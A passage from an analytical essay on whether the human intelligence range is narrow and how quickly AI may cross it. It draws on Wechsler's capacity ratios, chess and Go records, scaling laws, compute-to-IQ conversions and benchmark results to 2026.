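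Yudkowsky allows one exception to the rule, for differences between the sexes. Commenters on his post pointed out that selection can also preserve several versions of a gene indefinitely if each is useful when rare. They added that a gene can spread even when only 20% of people have the partner gene it depends on, as long as it does no harm in everyone else, though selection for it is then only a fifth as strong. These objections allow for more variety in temperament than Yudkowsky suggests, but they don't make a new mental organ much more likely.

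Yet a shared set of genes can produce very different adults. Tooby and Cosmides mention that diet decides whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, so a single bit of difference can have large results. Differences of quantity can also matter. Gwern uses the number of neurons as a rough guide to animal intelligence, and a capuchin monkey has almost 4 billion while a person has 86 billion. Nobody has found anything like a twentyfold difference in neuron count between healthy people, and brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence among them. So Yudkowsky is probably right that Einstein's brain was much closer to the village idiot's than to a chimpanzee's, but this is a claim about how the brains are built.

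The evolutionary argument does not establish one commenter's conclusion that AI would spend little time, if any, between the village idiot and Einstein. Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can change many parts of a design at once without waiting for genes to spread. But we can't infer from human genes how many changes engineers will need to make, or how much work each will take.

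### Wechsler's thousand people

The attempt to measure the range on physical scales goes back to David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests. His 1935 book, *The Range of Human Capacities*, is Gwern's main evidence that the range is small. William Stephenson's 1936 review describes the method. Wechsler searched the literature for usable measurements and found about 90 large studies. The smallest had around 200 people, and the largest gave the heights of 96,239 American soldiers. For each measurement, he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand and divided the larger value by the smaller. Leaving out the 1st and the 1,000th removed the values most likely to be abnormal cases or errors. He avoided the standard deviation because hardly any of the data followed a normal distribution.

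| Measurement | Ratio between the extremes |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Carbon dioxide produced per minute | 1.54 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a substitution code | 3.81 |

Gwern says the ratio is surprisingly often about two or three. Four of Stephenson's ten examples are in that range, five are lower and one is higher. Gwern sees no obvious reason why it shouldn't be 10 or 100, and hasn't yet seen a quantitative explanation. Wechsler was too fond of neat answers. He had once suggested that the ratio could be no greater than 2.718, the base of natural logarithms, and many of the ratios in the book seemed to cluster at powers of 1.26. Stephenson suspected that Wechsler was unconsciously searching for perfection.

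A more serious problem is that a ratio depends on where the scale starts. The ratio between body temperatures of 37.5 and 36 degrees Celsius is 1.04. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, it is 1.005. Height and weight have a natural zero, but IQ doesn't. On the modern scale, the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If psychologists had chosen an average of 500 and an SD of 100, the same two people would score about 210 and 790, a ratio of 3.8.

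Stephenson made a similar objection, citing an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 students a year as part of its entrance examination. Scores ranged from 50 to 400, an eightfold difference among university applicants alone. He thought that a more varied group, more questions and a longer test could push the ratio into the hundreds, since a slow candidate may finish almost nothing while a quick one keeps adding marks. He accepted Wechsler's results for physical traits but expected the mental range to be much wider. The ratio for intelligence seems to depend as much on how the test is designed as on the people taking it.

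Some mental measurements do have a natural zero, and Gwern relies on those. When people hear a list of digits and repeat it backwards, most manage between three and seven. English has millions of words, by Gwern's count. Most people know perhaps 25,000 of them, and a language model can learn several times as many. Gwern says that people react to a flash of light in 20 to 100 milliseconds. That figure is too low, since about 200 is typical, and an electronic circuit that responds in a trillionth of a second is more than a hundred billion times faster than that. On each of these scales, people score close together, and much better scores are possible.

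How closely people are bunched depends on practice, though. Memory competitors train themselves to recall hundreds of digits, so including them would raise the ratio of the highest score to the lowest from two or three to a hundred. Turkheimer notes in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what people can do now, not what they could do at their best. His ratios therefore describe people with whatever training they happened to have. Machines have also been far better than people at storing digits for decades, but that didn't make them good at reasoning. Performance well above the human range is possible, so machines have room to pass us, but this doesn't show how hard it will be to build machines that do.

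### Small edges and large results

Gwern has a stronger argument that small differences can have large consequences. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A delivery company that makes its routes 1–2% more efficient gains a lot, because its profits are only a few percent of its revenue. The effect is stronger when someone has many chances to make a mistake. If two chess players are equally good except that one blunders on 1% of moves and the other on 3%, the first gets through 40 moves without a blunder 67% of the time and the second 30%.

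Gwern's own example starts from whole games. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, reached a peak rating of 2882 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength. In 2016, the best program, Komodo, had a rating of 3358. A player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)),

which gives Komodo 0.94. If it won 94% of its games and lost the rest, Carlsen would win about one game in 16. To win a five-game match, he would need at least three of them, and the chance of that is about 0.2%. So Komodo would win 99.8% of matches.

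The 94% is Komodo's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, rather than its chance of winning. Komodo would also average 0.94 if it won 88% of games and drew the other 12%. In that case, Carlsen could never win a match, and he would avoid losing only by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. So Gwern's conclusion still holds. But Elo ratings are based on results, so the example shows how an edge in single games grows over a match, not that the program's thinking was only slightly better than Carlsen's.

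Gwern argues that much of life resembles a long match. Intelligence has little effect on any one day's decisions, but over a lifetime the luck averages out and the small benefits add up. This is a good reason to doubt that slight advantages stay slight. It also means that whether the human range is narrow depends on what we measure, because people who differ little in their moment-to-moment thinking can differ greatly in what they achieve.

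### Multiplying the factors

Gwern also suggests that wide differences in achievement may arise because traits multiply. Most people never publish a scientific paper, while the most prolific person in a thousand may publish more than a hundred, a far wider gap than Wechsler's ratios of two or three. If a scientist's output is the product of motivation, intelligence, creativity and other factors, modest differences in each would multiply into a huge difference in output.

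How well this works depends on whether the factors are correlated. Suppose five factors each have a 2.5-fold range between the extremes of a thousand people. If the person who is best on one factor is best on all of them, the ranges multiply to 2.5^5, or about 98, which is close to the hundredfold difference Gwern wants to explain.

If the five factors are independent, hardly anyone is near the top on all of them. Only one person in 10^15 would be in the top thousandth on all five. If the logarithm of each factor is normally distributed, the variances of the logarithms add, so the spread of the product's logarithm grows with the square root of the number of factors. Five factors that each have a 2.5-fold range then give a combined range of 2.5^√5, or about 8-fold. A hundredfold range would require about 25 independent factors.

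The truth is probably in between, because abilities tend to go together. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of logarithms, five factors give a range of about 21. So multiplication can turn small differences into much larger ones, but Gwern's version needs strong correlations or many factors. Even then, it can't explain why most people publish no papers, since multiplying positive numbers never gives zero. They publish none because they aren't scientists. Training and opportunity must account for part of the gap, as they do with the memory competitors.

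### Why progress would look sudden

A narrow range would also explain why AI so often surprises people. Gwern thinks we can judge performance well only within the human range. Everything below that range looks equally bad, so we can't see a trend and fall back on what we already believed about AI. When a program reaches the level of a weak human, experts can suddenly tell how good it is and become optimistic. A small further improvement then takes it past the best people. A person working with the program may still add something for a while, as happened in chess, but their help stops being useful within a few years.

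Suppose a program's score doubles every year, starting at a thousandth of the lowest human score, and the best people score 2.5 times as high as the worst. The program takes ten years to reach the bottom of the human range and only another 16 months to pass the top. Someone who checks on it after nine years may well dismiss it because it still can't match anyone, even though it will beat everyone two and a half years later.

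If the human range is a hundredfold, however, the same program takes more than six and a half years to cross it, long enough for everyone to notice. Progress may also slow near the top, as it does for the last fraction of a percent in route planning. Gwern's account of why people misjudge weak programs could be right even if the crossing is slow.

### From supercomputers to modest hardware

In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern predicts that although the first neural network to reach the human level may need a supercomputer for training, it will soon be possible to run it on far more modest hardware. Engineers can shrink today's networks after training because those networks have spare capacity, and Gwern sees no reason why they couldn't do the same to one that matches a person.

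Gwern expected prices to fall, and the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has fallen steeply. Shrinking a finished network can lower that cost, but so can better chips and better training methods. The fall therefore supports Gwern's forecast more than his reason for it. The evidence also covers only test scores, and the cost of matching a person at everything may not fall at the same rate.

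Cheap hardware matters because software is easy to copy. Gwern points out that producing a world-champion Go player requires searching among millions of children and then training the best for 15 years or more, while anyone with the files can copy the Go program AlphaZero to another computer. Once an AI matches the best person at some job, the number of equally good workers depends on how many computers are available to run it. That would give AI a large advantage even if it took decades to improve from the level of the worst human to that of the best.

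## The case that the human range is wide, and the record of AI crossing it

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, accepts that human brains are built almost alike but thinks we can infer very little from this about how fast machines will improve. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. If a slow car has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. An inventor whose home-made car has just reached walking pace can't expect the same jump, and may have two centuries of engineering to go.

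The cleverest people may likewise just have less flawed copies of a design that everyone shares. Grace also notes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago without quickly reaching those of living people.

Grace also explains why people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it is to engineer. Each generation brings new mutations, some of them harmful, and natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually. In the textbook model, a harmful variant settles at a frequency of about μ/s, where μ is the chance per generation that a mutation creates it and s is the fraction by which it reduces a carrier's number of offspring. If μ is one in 100 million and s is 0.1%, about one copy in 100,000 has the harmful variant. With enough places in the genome where such mutations can occur, everyone carries some, and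 some people carry more than others. Neither μ nor s depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain. Grace allows one exception, which is that the spread would be informative about this difficulty if the harm from a typical mutation tended to match the difficulty of designing a typical improvement.

The genetic evidence fits this only partly. Selection should keep seriously harmful variants rare, but much of the genetic influence that researchers have found in DNA comes from common variants. But Grace's main point doesn't depend on the variants being rare, because thousands of slight differences can make one copy of a design work better than another without anyone improving the design.

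All this undermines the inference from similar brains to rapid progress, but it doesn't show that the human range is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers differences in performance as evidence that it is. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were presumably already above average. AI Impacts concedes that training and motivation may explain much of the difference. The ratios also depend on the choice of scale, as Wechsler's did.

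### How long the games took

In most of the domains where machines have crossed the human range, they did not cross it quickly. They should have if the range were narrow, in the sense that crossing it takes little engineering.

| Field | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | over 30 |
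| Draughts | beginner | above the best human | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 21 |
| Image classification | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The start date is uncertain because it relies on a graph with no stated source, but the end date is better supported. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached an Elo rating of 2902, higher than any human has reached. The Go figure comes from Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and the draughts figure from AI Impacts (2020). For StarCraft, a strategy video game, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) counts from the computer opponent that came with the game, which could see things a human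 player could not.

Image classification is the exception, but its human range is poorly measured. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people labelled photographs, with five guesses at each, and their median score was 81%. The "trained" level comes from one researcher, who practised first and scored 94.9%. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so a human champion might have done much better, and AI may have crossed only part of the range in those three years.

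Beginners are a low starting point, and the time AI takes to go from average to best human performance matters more for work. In chess, this took roughly 21 years. The average player has a rating of about 1500. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading home chess computer had a rating of 1631 in 1984, and a program on an ordinary PC had passed the best humans by 2005. Progress didn't slow near the top. Computer ratings rose by about 30 points a year from 1957 to 1984, by nearly 60 a year until 2006 and by nearly 50 a year from then until 2020, although ratings from different sources aren't strictly comparable.

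However, the time chess programs took to cross the human range depended on how fast computers were improving. If hardware doubled in power every two years, it doubled about 25 times in those 49 years, a more than ten-million-fold increase. The computation behind leading AI models, adjusted for better algorithms, has lately been growing about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a ten-million-fold increase takes about six years. So the chess record is good evidence that crossing the range took a lot of progress, but much weaker evidence that it must take decades.

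Chess may also exaggerate how much computation it takes to cross the human range. Early programs tried every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. A position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further took about 30 times as much computation. Strong human players ignore most moves at a glance. When Go programs learned to do something similar, they took about six months to go from never having beaten a professional in an even game to beating one of the world's best players.

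### Mice, chimpanzees and Einstein

The blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, tried to reconcile this record with Yudkowsky's line of intelligence, which puts the village idiot and Einstein very close together. Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data. He thinks mutations can explain why people differ, but not why those differences should look large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person.

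Another possibility is that brains are bad at chess because they evolved for other things. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does only a few sums a second. A weak chess player may be using the brain in the same roundabout way, while a master has found how to use its real power. On this view, machines should cross the human range faster in tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander gave driving as a counterexample. It relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved to handle, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst drivers and the best.

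He also considered that machines may be far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and only average out to human level. He was surprised that the average would fall within the human range so often. A commenter's explanation seems right: we hold contests between people and machines only at tasks where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like filling out spreadsheets.

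Alexander thought the best explanation for the data was that Yudkowsky's line is wrong. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The idiot is still far above the chimpanzee, but most of the line lies between the idiot and Einstein. An AI project that gained four points a year would take 5 years to match the chimpanzee and about 37 years to get from the idiot to Einstein.

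His evidence for such a scale is thin. He compares 46 men, whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, with chimpanzees, whose brains range from 275 to 500. The spread among the men is 450, and the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee is 550 to 775, yet he says the two are about equal. The comparison also depends on subtracting sizes instead of dividing them. When brain size is adjusted for body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Humans are then 5 points above chimpanzees, which are only 2 points above mice, but the human score is three times the chimpanzee score, which is five times the mouse score.

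Alexander noticed that a wide human range is only partly reassuring. If evolution went so far beyond chimpanzees in so little time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

### The puzzle of brain size

AI researchers have measured what happens when they enlarge a design that works. As a network grows, its prediction error (the "loss") falls along a curve called a scaling law, of the form

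L = E + A/N^b,

where N is the number of adjustable connections, E is the error that no model could avoid, and A and b are constants. If b is 0.1, doubling the network removes 7% of the avoidable error, and making it ten times larger removes 21%.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2022), in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, found this hard to reconcile with human differences. Healthy people's brain volumes vary less than twofold, so if brains follow similar laws, people should barely differ. Yet someone three SDs above the average may advance a science, while someone three SDs below struggles with simple intellectual tasks. According to *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, an SD of brain volume is about 12% and corresponds to about 0.3 SDs of IQ. In the example above, a network 12% larger would have only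 1% less avoidable error. A correlation of 0.3 also leaves 91% of the variance in IQ to other causes. Gwern discusses the same mismatch in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), accepting that larger brains cause higher intelligence but finding the effect surprisingly small.

Millidge offers four ways out:

1. Small improvements in prediction may unlock a great many tasks around the human level. The error would then change little from one person to another while the number of problems they could solve changed a lot.
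2. The differences may be small in absolute terms. Test designers choose questions that some people can answer and others can't, and leave out both the countless things everyone can do and the things nobody can.
3. People may differ for reasons unrelated to size, such as harmful mutations that make neurons noisier. Noise would do most damage to long chains of reasoning, where small error rates add up as blunders do over a chess game.
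4. Brains may differ in architecture, so that some people get more out of each extra neuron. Millidge doubts this, because large differences in layout should show up in brain scans and would tend to sort people into distinct types instead of a smooth bell curve.

Millidge favours the first and third, with a little of the second, and these have different consequences for AI. If small improvements unlock many tasks, ordinary scaling should carry a machine through the human range quickly. If people differ mainly in their faults, a brain without those faults would outperform anyone who has ever lived, and a machine with the brain's capacity might start above the human range. Millidge points out that forecasts based on the brain's computing power would then be too slow.

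One commenter replied that human brains differ in more than volume. Researchers who measure a scaling law train the same network at several sizes and change nothing else. People also differ in the insulation around their nerve fibres, in energy supply and in general health, as if each training run had slightly different settings and used chips that made different errors. These differences average out in comparisons between species, so the effect of size is visible there, but they can hide it in comparisons between individuals. Millidge agreed that differences in settings explain a smooth spread of ability better than differences in architecture do. But he noted that large artificial networks usually tolerate small changes in their settings, so brains would have to be more sensitive to them. Even so, the reply largely removes the paradox, because a law about size doesn't predict how much people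 with similar brain sizes should differ.

### Converting the range into computation

A more direct approach is to ask how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) separates a weak human from a strong one. Redwood Research estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up about 1.2 SDs within a profession, while also making it somewhat faster and cheaper to run. Redwood attaches "huge error bars" to the 1.2 SD figure.

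Part of the evidence comes from comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 did better by 0.5 standard deviations (SDs) on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school test and 1.9 on calculus, with two other results in between. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the gain was roughly one SD per tenfold increase. Later OpenAI models also gained about one SD at programming contests with each roughly tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

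Other evidence gives higher estimates. Extrapolating from brain volume gives 2 to 6 SDs. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, or about 4 SDs per factor of ten. But progress looks quick in a single run because the method has already been developed, and earlier Go programs had taken decades to cover the same range.

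Another way to convert effective compute into IQ points starts from single test questions. On many modern IQ tests, the chance that a person answers a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10% to 90% over roughly 50 IQ points. AI models' scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute increases about tenfold. Equating the two gives 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Redwood's estimate is 18 in the same units.

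| IQ points per factor of ten | Median to best of 2 million (75 points) | IQ 55 to 145 (90 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (Redwood Research) | 4.2 factors of ten, 3.5 years | 5.0 factors, 4.2 years |
| 25 (questions, low) | 3.0 factors, 2.5 years | 3.6 factors, 3.0 years |
| 50 (questions, central) | 1.5 factors, 1.3 years | 1.8 factors, 1.5 years |
| 100 (questions, high) | 0.8 factors, 0.6 years | 0.9 factors, 0.8 years |

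The figures in years are based on the pace in Redwood's essay, 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. Neither conversion is strong evidence. Redwood was estimating what happens after AI matches the best researchers, when returns may differ, and it suspects its figure is too fast near the top of the human range. The question-based estimate compares one question with a whole benchmark, and benchmark designers choose how hard to make their questions. A proper test would give people and models the same unpublished questions and measure both curves.

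Still, the central estimates put the range from IQ 55 to 145 at a factor of 60 to 100,000 in effective compute, which is wide compared with differences in brain volume. At the recent pace, AI would cross it in only a few years. Yudkowsky can therefore be right that the crossing will seem quick even if his opponents are right about how much work it takes.

### The record to December 2026

IQ-style tests of AI models fit the slower conversion. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project includes an offline set of questions, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. The best scores on this set rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 90 points would take about five years. However, a model's score doesn't mean the same thing as a person's, because some items are much easier for models than for people and others are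 much harder.

AI improved faster on a benchmark of practical virology, which tests a narrower skill. Of the expert virologists who took the test, OpenAI's models outscored 43% with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 and 94% with o3 in April 2025. That is a rise of 1.7 SDs relative to experts in under two years.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) places people and models on one scale, built from many technical and scientific benchmarks. An average human scores 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, an expert in the field 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored just above the skilled generalist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a year later, matched the expert. The gap between expert and top performer is as large as that between average and expert, which supports the view that the human range is wide. If models kept gaining one point a year,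 they would take about four years to go from average to top.

Robots were crossing the human range slowly when AI Impacts compiled its examples some years ago. It had the impression that they were still at the low end of that range on some tasks, and it cited one researcher's estimate that 20 years of work had brought robotic grasping less than 1% of the way to human level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, still failed about one attempt in three.

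Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe this mixture as rapid crossings along a jagged frontier. Between 2023 and 2026, AI passed expert level on many well-specified tasks, such as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and structured medical diagnosis. The length of the tasks it could complete with 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. Those results favour Yudkowsky's picture of a quick crossing. But Margondai and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that people still had decisive advantages in areas such as staying reliable over long tasks, learning from few examples and knowing the limits of their own knowledge.

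### Why there is no single crossing time

Suppose a job needs three abilities, and AI takes two years to go from the worst human level to the best at each. If it reaches the worst human level at the first in 2020, the second in 2024 and the third in 2028, it will be superhuman at some of the abilities and subhuman at others for most of the decade. Its average score will be within the human range for years. It won't match the best people at all three until 2030, so the crossing takes two years if we follow one ability and ten if we follow all of them.

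Real abilities are spread out similarly. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates the scores of models and people into four groups of abilities. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models had passed every level of human performance by summer 2026, though that may reflect memory more than scientific skill. On agentic tasks, they were only then reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, and if the trend stays linear, they would pass the top human levels in 2027 and 2028.
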